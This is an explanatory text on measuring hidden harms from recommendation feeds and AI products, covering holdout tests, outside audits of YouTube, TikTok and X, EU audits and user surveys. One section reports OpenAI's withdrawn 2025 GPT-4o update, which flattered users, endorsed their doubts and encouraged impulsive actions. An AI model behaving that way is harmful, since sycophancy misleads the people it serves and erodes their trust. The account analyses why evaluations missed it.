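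Simple predictions work fairly well for the outcomes companies usually track. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared predictions from the first 14 days of Netflix tests with the results after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That figure overstates how well the method works, because most changes had no significant effect and the 63 days include the first 14. Of the changes predicted to be winners, 79% were winners after 63 days, and these made up 65% of all the winners. None of the changes predicted to be winners proved significantly harmful by the company's measure. But 63 days is still short for detecting a loss that builds up over years, and the tests tracked Netflix's own metrics, not how satisfied viewers were with their evenings.

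Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, has used a more elaborate method to look for early signals. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) reports on people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them then became active on at least three days a week for two weeks. The researchers screened roughly 1,000 signals from the day in between to see which ones predicted the change. People who clicked on many images were more likely to become active, but less likely once the researchers adjusted for how many images each person had seen. Saving images still predicted becoming active after the adjustment. Given one person who became active and one who didn't, the model correctly picked out the one who did 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

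This is a sensible way to discard misleading signals, but Wang and colleagues treat retention and time spent as evidence of value to users. They show, for example, that people return about two hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. They call a chain of related images a "rabbit hole" and reward the ranking for leading people into productive ones.

Retention is a doubtful target when people may return out of habit, dependence or a lack of alternatives. A fall in retention is more informative than a rise, as with Bing, although a tool that solves a problem faster may also get fewer visits. Pinterest's method would work just as well with a different target. A company could ask people three months later whether they were satisfied with how they had spent their time on the service, and look for early signals that predict satisfaction.

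### Who bears the loss

One of Pinterest's launches shows why averages aren't enough. The company began to penalize images that people opened and then left within a second. Overall results for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement were declining among less active users. These users tend to decide faster, so a one-second visit from them was a weaker sign of disappointment. The team lowered the threshold for them to half a second, and in a month-long test the trend in daily and weekly use was positive for both less active and more active users.

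When a loss is concentrated in a few users, it is much easier to detect by testing the right subgroup. Detecting an average loss of 0.03 SD takes 17,400 people per group. If the whole loss falls on one user in ten, each of them loses 0.3 SD, and about 175 of them per group are enough. A random sample of 1,750 users per group would contain about that many.

It is hard to know which subgroup to examine. If analysts check 20 subgroups by the 5% standard, they should expect about one false alarm even when nothing is wrong. Dividing the 5% by 20 solves this but nearly doubles the number of people needed in each subgroup. A company can avoid much of that increase by naming a few groups before the test begins, such as teenagers, new users and the heaviest users. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they often see large differences between countries, ages or levels of use, while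 others had found them rare.

### Counting posts that break the rules

Platforms also track how often people see posts that violate their policies. This is a useful measure of abuse, but nothing the woman saw that evening broke a rule, so the count would be zero no matter how much of the hour she regretted.

A company can reduce violations and still have an incentive to show unpleasant posts. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts the closer they get to the limit of what a platform allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. A ranking can therefore favor posts just inside that limit even if the company removes everything beyond it.

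Classifiers, the programs that label such posts, also miss some of what users experience. They may label a comment harmless even though the recipient knows that the sender has been harassing her for months. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Meta survey that asked people what they had encountered in the past week, including bullying and pages with too many ads. In one 2020 experiment on Instagram, recent changes had not reduced the number of people reporting bullying, but those who reported it described it as less severe, an improvement that a count of violations would not have shown.

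Another repair is to make more use of small signs of dislike. Negative reactions on Facebook are about 0.5% as common as positive ones. Yet when Facebook trained a model on signals such as taps on the "X" in the corner of a post, and used its predictions to rank posts, a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%. The prevalence of what Facebook calls viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

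### Incident databases

After a system is released, researchers and regulators can consult public databases of AI incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* sorted 499 incidents from two such databases into 41 types of harm. Impersonation or identity theft came up 108 times and political manipulation 95 times. Addiction, over-reliance and lost opportunity came up once each.

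These counts provide almost no evidence of how common the three harms are, because such databases rarely capture gradual losses. One of the two requires an incident to be sudden. The researchers also recorded only the most severe harms in each incident, two at most, so they could omit a minor harm even when a report mentioned it.

The AI Incident Database relies on news coverage, and journalists cover only some of what happens, according to Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors (quoted in Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models don't fill the gap, because they require companies to report only the most serious cases. A rise in the number of recorded incidents can also mislead, because part of it reflects growing media interest in AI.

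Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, is helping to develop a framework for interpreting these reports with methods from disease surveillance. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) gives the example of pesticides, which can harm many people in scattered places. Farmworkers, doctors, laboratories, poison control centers and state governments all contribute information, which can reveal a pattern that no single doctor would see.

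That approach would help with gradual harms that people notice, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. But unlike a farmworker with a rash, who has a reason to see a doctor, the woman with the feed has no reason to contact anyone, so somebody would have to ask her. Wei and Heim also distinguish harmful events from hazards, which are conditions in a system that can lead to harm. A reporting system that accepts reports of hazards could include a company's finding that users in a holdout were better off than everyone else, even if no user had complained.

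### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had gone through several of these checks. It made the model, then the main one in ChatGPT, flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through.

Offline tests of the model's personality and of skills such as math and coding generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The A/B test also looked good, but OpenAI judged it by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which can favor flattery. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover it. Some expert testers sensed a problem, but some were more concerned about changes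 in tone and style.

The update also combined several changes, including new uses of ratings, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have led the model to flatter users. Small launches can do harm in combination in this way even when each one passes its tests.

A longer test might not have helped if OpenAI had judged it by retention. Users were more likely to return daily to the version that became the update, according to four employees cited in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that this version did too much to keep conversations going.

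OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the staff monitoring it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It then changed its release reviews so that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty can block a launch even when the A/B results look good. The reviews now include tests for sycophancy. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to testing by hand, and said it might let volunteers try some models before release.

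Later in 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. In that test, another language model grades ChatGPT's replies for content that encourages unhealthy attachment. The test can detect a reply that tells a lonely user he needs nobody else, but it can't show whether he sees his friends less after six months of replies that all passed.

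## Auditing a feed from outside

People outside a company can't run its A/B tests, but they can examine what a feed shows and compare it with what another ranking would have shown. Their evidence comes mainly from scripted accounts, inspections done with the company's help, records that users donate, and browser extensions that capture a live feed.

### Scripted accounts

A sock puppet is an account that a program runs while posing as a person. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, describe the method in three steps. Researchers give each puppet a history, usually by having it play a set of videos. The puppet then opens one more video, the seed, and records what the site recommends, often following the recommendations several layers deep. Finally, the researchers compare the recommendations that puppets with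 different histories or seeds received.

Even identical puppets receive different recommendations, because new videos keep arriving and platforms test features on some accounts. Chandio and colleagues therefore ran matching puppets within seconds of each other and subtracted the differences that arose between identical ones. Watching 32 fringe videos rather than 32 popular ones on the same topics changed the average view count of the recommended videos by 0.8 to 1.8 million. Using a different seed, the last video watched, with the same history changed it by 1.5 to 2.9 million. Because the seed had a larger effect than the 32 videos before it, an audit of how YouTube treats fans of conspiracy theories may mostly measure the effect of which seed the researchers chose.

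The same study tested shortcuts, because a large audit can take thousands of hours of machine time. Puppets that watched only a tenth of each video got recommendations that didn't differ significantly from those of puppets that watched more. But each comparison involved only a few runs. When the researchers compared watching half of each video with watching a quarter, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average views ran from −3.5 million to +1.5 million. That range includes differences larger than the effect of changing the seed, so the result is weak evidence that watching time doesn't matter.

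Puppet accounts are useful for testing how a site responds to a particular behavior, because researchers control everything the account does, but they are poor evidence of what people experience. Puppet audits of YouTube found that watching conspiracy videos leads the site to recommend more of them, but browsing records suggest that recommendations aren't the main route by which real people reach extreme videos, according to *Auditing the audits*. Puppet audits also can't measure whether people would rather have spent their time on something else.

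### Repeating the TikTok audits

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier puppet audits, one of them more than three years old. They opened new accounts and ran them in pairs. In each of four sessions, about a day apart, both accounts scrolled through 250 videos. One account only watched, while the other did something differently, such as watching certain videos for longer, liking them or following their creators. The researchers then compared the two feeds, mainly by hashtag.

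The earlier audits found that following a creator changed the feed most, and that watching mattered about as much as liking. In the repeat, watching had the strongest effect, and the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were about 10% similar, compared with 35% in one of the earlier audits.

TikTok may have changed its ranking, but Mosnar and colleagues also found problems with the audits. Some earlier puppets had watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others. In the repeat, the researchers used the EU's data protection law to request TikTok's records of their own accounts. The records included nearly all the viewing but, for most accounts, no likes or follows. Genuine users' likes and follows on TikTok's website were also missing, although likes and follows in the mobile app appeared as expected. TikTok may have ignored those actions on the website,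 in which case the finding that following has a weak effect is poor evidence about people on their phones.

The choice of measure mattered too, because an auditor could use the same recordings to describe the effect of location as enormous or modest. By the share of hashtags in common, feeds in different countries were mostly about a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. When two videos counted as similar if they shared even one hashtag, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80% to 90% within the United States.

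TikTok banned five of the accounts toward the end of the audit and 15 more afterward. The work took about nine person-months, partly because the earlier teams had published incomplete code or no code that still worked. An audit that nobody can repeat is of limited use to a regulator, who needs to know whether a platform improved after a warning.

### How many friends, how long a session

*Auditing the audits* used a simulated version of Twitter to test two more choices: how many accounts a puppet follows and how far it scrolls. The study trained models on real users' likes and retweets, then built ranked and chronological feeds for 6,363 French accounts.

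For users who followed between 10 and 100 accounts, the median tweet was 2.8 hours old in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked one. For users who followed a realistic number of accounts, the figures were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. An audit using puppet accounts that follow few others would therefore measure a gap of 2 hours, when the gap for typical users is 3.7 hours. Three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, but the puppets in one 2020 audit followed fewer than 60.

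For the variety of authors, a small audit overstates the ranking's effect instead. The ranking seems to reduce variety by 40% if an auditor reads only the first 10 tweets, but the reduction is 30% at realistic session lengths, with a median of 30 tweets. Because the errors go in both directions, no single correction would fix every result from a small puppet audit. The exact sizes might differ on the real service, which uses many more signals than likes and retweets.

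### Inspection with the company's help

A company can let researchers use its records to compare large groups of users it has randomly assigned to different feeds. Twitter's own researchers did this with nearly two million people over several years and reported that the ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left. No outsider could measure an average that precisely, but in a study like this outsiders can't choose the question or easily check the data.

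An average across users can also mislead. *Auditing the audits* describes a simulation in which tweets by far-right members of the French parliament appeared 70% more often in ranked feeds than in chronological ones. When the researchers divided users by their politics, they found the ranking mostly favored politicians each user already agreed with. Far-left users saw 42% more tweets from Communist members and 31% fewer from the centrist party LREM.

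Even the direction of an effect can depend on what the auditor counts. The ranking showed far-left users 34% more tweets from members of the far-left party LFI, but 10% fewer of these users saw any such tweets.

### Records from real users

In data donation, volunteers ask a platform for a copy of their data and pass it to researchers, who reconstruct what the volunteers watched and when. Volunteers can also install a browser extension that records each post as it appears. One such extension, Horus, supplied data on user behavior for the Twitter simulation. Over about 15 months, it recorded 739 active users viewing tweets 16.7 million times and liking roughly one tweet in 180.

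These records show what people saw. The most common source of error is that people who agree to such close observation may differ from those who refuse. The company's file can also have gaps, like TikTok's missing likes. A record of one feed shows that the woman watched the man with the vise, but not what a different ranking would have offered her. An extension can capture two feeds at the same moment for comparison, and a survey can add her opinion of both.

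### Twitter's ranking and its users' ratings

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports an audit of this kind. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension recorded the first 10 tweets Twitter's ranking had chosen for each person, while hiding the page so that participants couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the 10 most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed.

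Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they reported which emotions the author expressed, which emotions they felt themselves and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They also marked which tweets were about political or social issues. The table shows how the ranked tweets compared with the chronological ones, in SD of the chronological ratings:

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
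|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility toward an opposing political group (+0.24 SD) and made readers feel worse about their political opponents (−0.17 SD). Readers felt slightly happier (+0.12 SD), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, since a company presumably keeps the version that people come back to.

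The ranked feed narrowly beat the chronological feed on the question closest to users' own benefit, so the audit is not evidence that most users would have been better off with the chronological one. The ranking fell short on politics, where participants wanted the tweets it chose less than those in their chronological feeds. Twitter's internal tests had nevertheless found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed.

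The design could detect an effect as small as 0.06 SD without thousands of people in each group, because each person rated both feeds and differences between people largely canceled out.

The researchers also built a third feed from the 10 tweets, out of about 20, that each person most wanted to see. It was bound to score better on what people wanted to see, because their answers determined the ranking. More informatively, it also contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than Twitter's ranking.

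It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly from their feelings after seeing Twitter's ranking. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and the feed didn't become more one-sided.

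Twitter could have chosen from far more than 20 tweets, and might have found civil ones from the other side. It would also have had to predict most of the answers, which platforms do poorly. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and they had to consider every tweet, including those they would normally have scrolled past. Their politics could have affected how they judged a tweet's tone, but labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results.

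### X's ranking and its users' values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people what they care about in general, rather than about individual tweets as in the previous audit. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They used a survey to rank 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, by their importance to each person. An extension recorded the ranked "For You" feed and the posts from followed accounts, and a language model identified the values that each post expressed.

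The researchers then estimated how the values expressed in a post from a followed account affected its chance of reaching the For You feed. Expressing tradition, security and obedience to rules raised that chance most, while expressing care for others or concern for nature lowered it. The researchers also correlated the feed's order of values with each person's. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relationship.

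Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. What the ranking amplified correlated with users' values at −0.15. The other results differed by party:

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What users thought it amplified | +0.03 | +0.16 |
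| Posts they liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

A second, preregistered study found −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch for Republicans may not be real. The regression also describes one average pattern for the whole sample. If Republicans care more about tradition and security, that pattern would suit them better even if X's software treated everyone alike.

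The correlation for amplification shows only the direction in which the ranking shifts a feed relative to the posts from accounts the user chose. A feed can therefore still reflect the user's values when the correlation is negative. For example, someone who follows many charities may still see more posts about caring than about anything else, even if the ranking removes a few of them.

The researchers' main explanation is replies. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded likes, reposts and replies, yet Twitter's 2023 weight for a predicted reply was 27 times its weight for a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post she dislikes may therefore be shown more posts like it, reply to some of them and be shown even more.

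This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The personal engagement data consist of 961 actions by 149 participants, which would include only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment. Stanford Report's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* goes further than the paper when it says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the study, this held at most for replies, and only among Democrats.

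X did not answer a request for comment, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote on the platform that the model predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait," and that the company had known angry replies were bringing people more of it. In July 2026, he said, X made predicted replies count 15 times as much on friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The post 404 Media quotes includes no data to support that figure, but it does confirm, from inside the company, that replies were causing the kind of problem the researchers suspected.

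### From mismatch to damage

Both audits show a mismatch between what a ranking selects and what people say they want or value, but neither shows that the mismatch did anyone lasting harm. The anger a reader feels after a tweet may pass within hours. When researchers working with Meta changed the rankings on Facebook and Instagram, they found no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. Rankings can still affect people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) needed a randomized experiment to show that seven weeks of X's ranked feed made political opinions more conservative.

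The audits could also understate the effect of ranking, because ranking influences the chronological feed too. People follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and writers learn which posts it ranks highly. Users may also not notice a problem. Epstein's participants thought the ranking suited their values better than it did. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a study that used an extension to alter people's feeds, about 74% of participants reported no effect on their experience.

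Each audit also covers one short period, and X has changed its ranking since both studies. To show that a shortfall persists, researchers would have to repeat the same measurements over months or years.

### The audits that European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditors can examine internal documents and code and question staff, which outside researchers usually can't do. Among other things, they check whether a service explains in plain language the main factors behind its recommendations, lets users change their recommendation settings easily, and offers a feed that doesn't rely on profiling them.

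*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which came out in late 2024. The auditors used methods from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing managers and repeating a procedure to see whether it works. These methods are better suited to a payroll system that works the same way every month than to a ranking that changes constantly.

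Auditors checked the same duty in different ways. YouTube's auditor compared recommendations before and after changing the settings. For Facebook and Instagram, the same firm confirmed in two nearly identical reports that users could find and change the option. TikTok's auditor said it could not determine whether the options had worked throughout the period. X's auditor cut back its planned tests because the necessary experts weren't available, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability*.

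Companies also defined the law's terms differently, and a company that supplies its own definition partly decides how hard the test will be. The law requires that users be able to reach the setting "directly and easily." Pinterest took this to mean a pop-up followed by a route through the settings menu, while Snap defined "easily accessible" as available to all users.

An auditor's candor could also count against the platform. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube received a positive conclusion on a claim about identifying minors that had no published method or accuracy figure. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers. X then hired BDO instead, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).

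In the first round, every service except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion, and in the second, 19 of 23 received negative opinions, according to Compact (2026). These verdicts cover many legal duties and don't measure how much users benefit from a feed.

The published checks are unlikely to reveal a small loss spread across all users. Confirming that people can switch to another feed doesn't show whether those who stay are worse off. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found little discussion of platforms' own data in the audit reports, and asks whether auditors considered user surveys at all. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes auditors as reluctant to assess the wider risks of recommender systems. Solarova and colleagues propose adding scripted accounts, which could catch a platform that targets ads at children but can't show whether real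 users would have preferred a different feed.

The law allows for a better test because platforms must assess risks that include harm to users' well-being. An auditor could ask for the results of long-run holdouts. It could also ask a random sample of users to rate posts from the current feed and from a feasible alternative. On Twitter, ratings from 806 people were enough to detect a difference of 0.06 SD.

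## Asking users and following them over time

An audit covers a short period, so researchers who want to know whether a shortfall lasts have to question users repeatedly. Only users can say whether they regret how they spent an evening, but survey results also depend on how the question is worded, what users remember and who replies.

### Five ways to ask

A researcher could ask the woman with the feed about the vise video while it is on her screen, about the hour as she closes the app, or about her whole week on Sunday. He could also send several short questions a day to her phone, a method called experience sampling, or recruit her to a panel, a group of people who answer the same questions every few months. Each method has its own weaknesses:

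| Method | Wording | Recall | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one post | "Do you like it?" and "Was it worth your time?" get different answers | Little to forget | People scrolling fast skip the question |
| Regret after a session | "Regret" may suggest that she ought to feel some | The last few minutes may color the whole hour | People who leave in a hurry don't reply |
| "In the last seven days" | People disagree about what counts as bullying | Older events slip into the week, and dull ones drop out | People with a grievance may be keener to reply |
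| Several prompts a day | Questions must be very short | Little to forget | People ignore prompts when they are absorbed or upset |
| Repeated panel | Changing a word can look like a change in users | Depends on the period each question covers | Busy or unhappy members quit |

Memory is unreliable even for plain facts. *How Well Do People Report Time Spent on Facebook?* compared people's answers with the company's server logs. People overestimated how long they spent and underestimated how often they visited, and answers to even the best question correlated with the logs at only 0.42. In Pew Research Center's *What Twitter users say versus what they do* (2023), people reported their follower counts fairly accurately, but some who had recently posted about politics said they hadn't. They may have forgotten, or they may have defined politics more narrowly than the researchers did.

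Selective response can distort a survey's results even when every answer is honest. Suppose 20% of users regret their evening, and 10% of them answer the survey, compared with 5% of everyone else. Then 33% of respondents will report regret. If another version of the feed leaves 25% of users with regrets, and response rates are the same, 40% of respondents will report it. Both figures are much too high, but the two versions are still in the right order. A survey is therefore more trustworthy for comparing two randomly assigned groups than for estimating how common an experience is, as long as the feed doesn't change who replies.

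Experience sampling avoids most memory errors and can show how people's reactions differ. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens et al., 2020) surveyed 63 Dutch teenagers six times a day for a week. After browsing social media, 46% tended to feel better and 10% worse, while the rest showed little change. But 10% is only about six teenagers, and teenagers may pick up their phones because they already feel low. The prompts can also change the behavior they are meant to measure, since a question about mood may make a teenager stop scrolling.

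### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

In the summer of 2021, Instagram ran a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), which asked a random sample of its users about 22 kinds of problems, from bullying to an app that kept freezing. An internal presentation by Instagram (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, explains the method. Each person answered questions about five of the problems, chosen at random, and could say that each had happened in the past week, longer ago, or never.

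The middle answer reduces a common error. If people can say only yes or no about the past week, some will say yes to report something that happened a month ago. According to internal pages collected in Bejar (2023), *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, Instagram took the three answers from an older company survey, whose designers had added the middle one for this reason. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Facebook, worked on the new survey as a consultant.

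Instagram also asked many of the survey questions to a holdout group of users who had not received the changes its well-being teams made in the first half of 2021. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Users with the changes were less likely to report disturbing violence or difficulty posting, but more likely to report worries about how Instagram used their data. This comparison is the strongest part of the survey because errors caused by memory or question wording should affect both groups about equally.

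In the past week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five problems they were asked about. In an email to Mark Zuckerberg, Bejar described this as 51% of users having had "a bad or harmful experience." That wording overstates the harm, since one of the problems was the app crashing. But nobody answered questions about all 22 problems, so the share who had experienced at least one of the 22 must have been higher.

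People who felt they had seen too many ads or too many political posts reported experiencing this more times per week than people with any other complaint. These two complaints are also the closest to low-grade misoptimization. Too many ads ranked first as well when Instagram multiplied the share of people affected by each problem by how often it happened to them. Instagram also asked how long people's emotional reactions lasted, which matters because an irritation that fades in a minute does much less harm than one that spoils an evening.

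The survey also shows that using the wrong denominator can nearly double a result. Bejar's email said that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. He later explained that the figures for each age group covered only people who had reported at least one problem. In that age group, 54.1% had done so, which reduces the share to 13.2% of all respondents aged 13 to 15. The research team's corrected figure was 13%, according to Bejar's testimony as quoted by Rappler. The same correction would reduce the share who had been bullied from 21.8% to about 12%, and the share who had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts from 39.4% to about 21%. These are still large numbers of children, though only 67.5% of respondents finished the survey and gave their age.

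Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition, according to Claims Journal (2026). He also said the company generally doesn't share survey results. He has a point, as the mistaken age figures show. But a company that thinks its users' answers are unreliable could publish them with the questions and response rates, so others could judge how large the errors are.

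### A tiny share of views and a large share of people

Meta publishes a different measure of abuse, called prevalence, which is the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. Facebook (2019) explains that content causes harm by being seen, so a single viral post can matter more than thousands that nobody opens. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021) put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Instagram that quarter at 5 to 6 views in every 10,000.

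Yet in the survey, which ended just as that period began, 31.1% of people aged 22 to 26 said they had seen someone bullied on Instagram in the past week, compared with 10.6% of people aged 45 and over.

Both can be true because people view a great many posts. Let *p* be the share of views that contain bullying and *N* the number of posts a person views in a week. If each view carries the same risk, independently of every other view, the chance of seeing at least one case is:

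1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With *p* at 5.5 in 10,000, the results are:

| Posts viewed per day | Posts viewed per week | Chance of seeing bullying that week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 210 | 11% |
| 100 | 700 | 32% |
| 300 | 2,100 | 69% |

At 100 posts a day, a person would average more than two weeks between cases, but about a third of such people would see one in any given week. The close match with the survey is partly luck, since the numbers of posts are invented.

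Assuming that each view is independent is also unrealistic. Someone who follows a quarrel may see ten abusive comments in a row, while most people see none. If people always saw bullying in bursts of ten views, only about 4% of those who viewed 700 posts a week would see any. Clustering would therefore leave much of the survey result unexplained.

Different definitions can account for more of the gap. Instagram's survey counted insults, disrespect and leaving someone out. Meta's figure covered only violations that the company could recognize without further information, such as a user's report, according to The Business Standard's *Facebook gives estimate of bullying, harassment on its platforms for first time*. When Bejar's 16-year-old daughter posted about cars, someone commented, "Get back to the kitchen." The comment upset her deeply but came nowhere near breaking a rule. Bejar told Zuckerberg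 that the company didn't know what share of the content that people experienced as harassment violated its policies.

Neither number can replace the other, because prevalence can show whether moderators are removing more abuse, while the survey can show how many people still feel mistreated. Companies have published prevalence figures much more readily than survey results. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by 52 attorneys general over harm to young users for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), an independent auditor will have access to the company's raw data, but the auditor's reports will apparently be confidential. Bejar, who testified at the trial, said that the harm young people experience "must be independently measured."

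### Letting users report

Few people complain to a platform, even about things that upset them. Bejar estimated in his email that 1% of Instagram users who had a bad experience reported it, and that the company removed the content in 2% of reported cases. By that estimate, two in 10,000 people with a bad experience would see the content taken down.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, tried to collect complaints independently. For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), it gave volunteers a browser extension with a button for reporting videos they wished they hadn't watched. More than 37,000 people installed it, and they sent in 3,362 reports. YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos, but a YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of viewing time, so the 71% alone doesn't show that people regret recommended videos more often. A better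 comparison is that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. Even this doesn't show that the ranking was at fault, since people who search already know roughly what they want.

Mozilla's next study, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), tested whether users could correct YouTube's recommendations. Its browser extension added a button for rejecting a video. Pressing the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback for each group of volunteers, and none for a control group. Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations similar to the rejected video, while "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%. This suggests that people who tell YouTube what they don't want will still get most of the recommendations they are trying to avoid. Because Mozilla varied the feedback, this is stronger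 evidence than its earlier collection of regrets.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a more permanent system. It has three components:

1. People affected by a particular system report specific experiences that seem wrong to them.
2. An organization combines the reports over time to find out how the system behaves.
3. Certain patterns in the reports lead the organization to act, for example by restoring an earlier version.

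The model is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System in the United States. One report of a heart problem after a vaccination proves little, because some people would have had heart problems anyway. So officials compare the number of reports for each vaccine with the number they would expect, and investigate any unusually high count. After COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the reports showed that the added risk was mostly in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have found this sooner if they had split the reports by age and sex from the start.

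Analyzing the reports together is essential. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. This can help the person who complained, but the bureau doesn't analyze the complaints as a group. Academics who did found troubling patterns.

For AI systems, the nearest substitute for a reporting system has been social media. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update in 2025 partly because so many people posted screenshots of it on Twitter, where likes and reposts served as a rough count of how many users agreed. A feed that is slightly too hard to put down doesn't make a funny screenshot the way flattery does. A dedicated reporting system could collect complaints about such a feed that nobody would bother to post.

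But like the pesticide reports described earlier, such a system misses harms that nobody notices. A patient with chest pain knows when she was vaccinated, but a loss from a feed has no clear start date. If all users lose a little, no subgroup stands out, and the "normal" level of complaints already includes the harm.

### What following people can prove

A panel can show whether an experience persists. Since 2023, the Neely Center at the University of Southern California has repeatedly surveyed a nationally representative panel of American adults about the services they use. The questions cover bad experiences in the past 28 days as well as good ones, such as learning something useful or feeling connected to others. If bad experiences become more common on one service but not on others, a change in the national mood probably isn't the cause. The increase could still come from new users, news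 events or changes to the company's software, which are hard to distinguish using the panel data.

Researchers also use panels to study whether heavier use makes people worse off. Suppose Ana spends one hour a day on a feed and rates her life 8 out of 10, while Ben spends three hours and rates his 6. Between them, each extra hour goes with a rating one point lower. A month later, both spend an hour more than before, and their ratings haven't changed. This within-person comparison suggests that the extra hour had no effect on their ratings. The original gap, a between-person difference, may exist because Ben lost his job and has more time and more worries.

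Within-person comparisons remove the effect of anything that stays the same about a person, such as temperament, but not the effect of things that change. If Ana's marriage breaks up in March, she may scroll more and feel worse that month even if the scrolling is harmless or a comfort. Repeated measurements let researchers test whether heavier use comes before or after a low mood. But questions asked a year apart can easily miss a cycle that takes a week.

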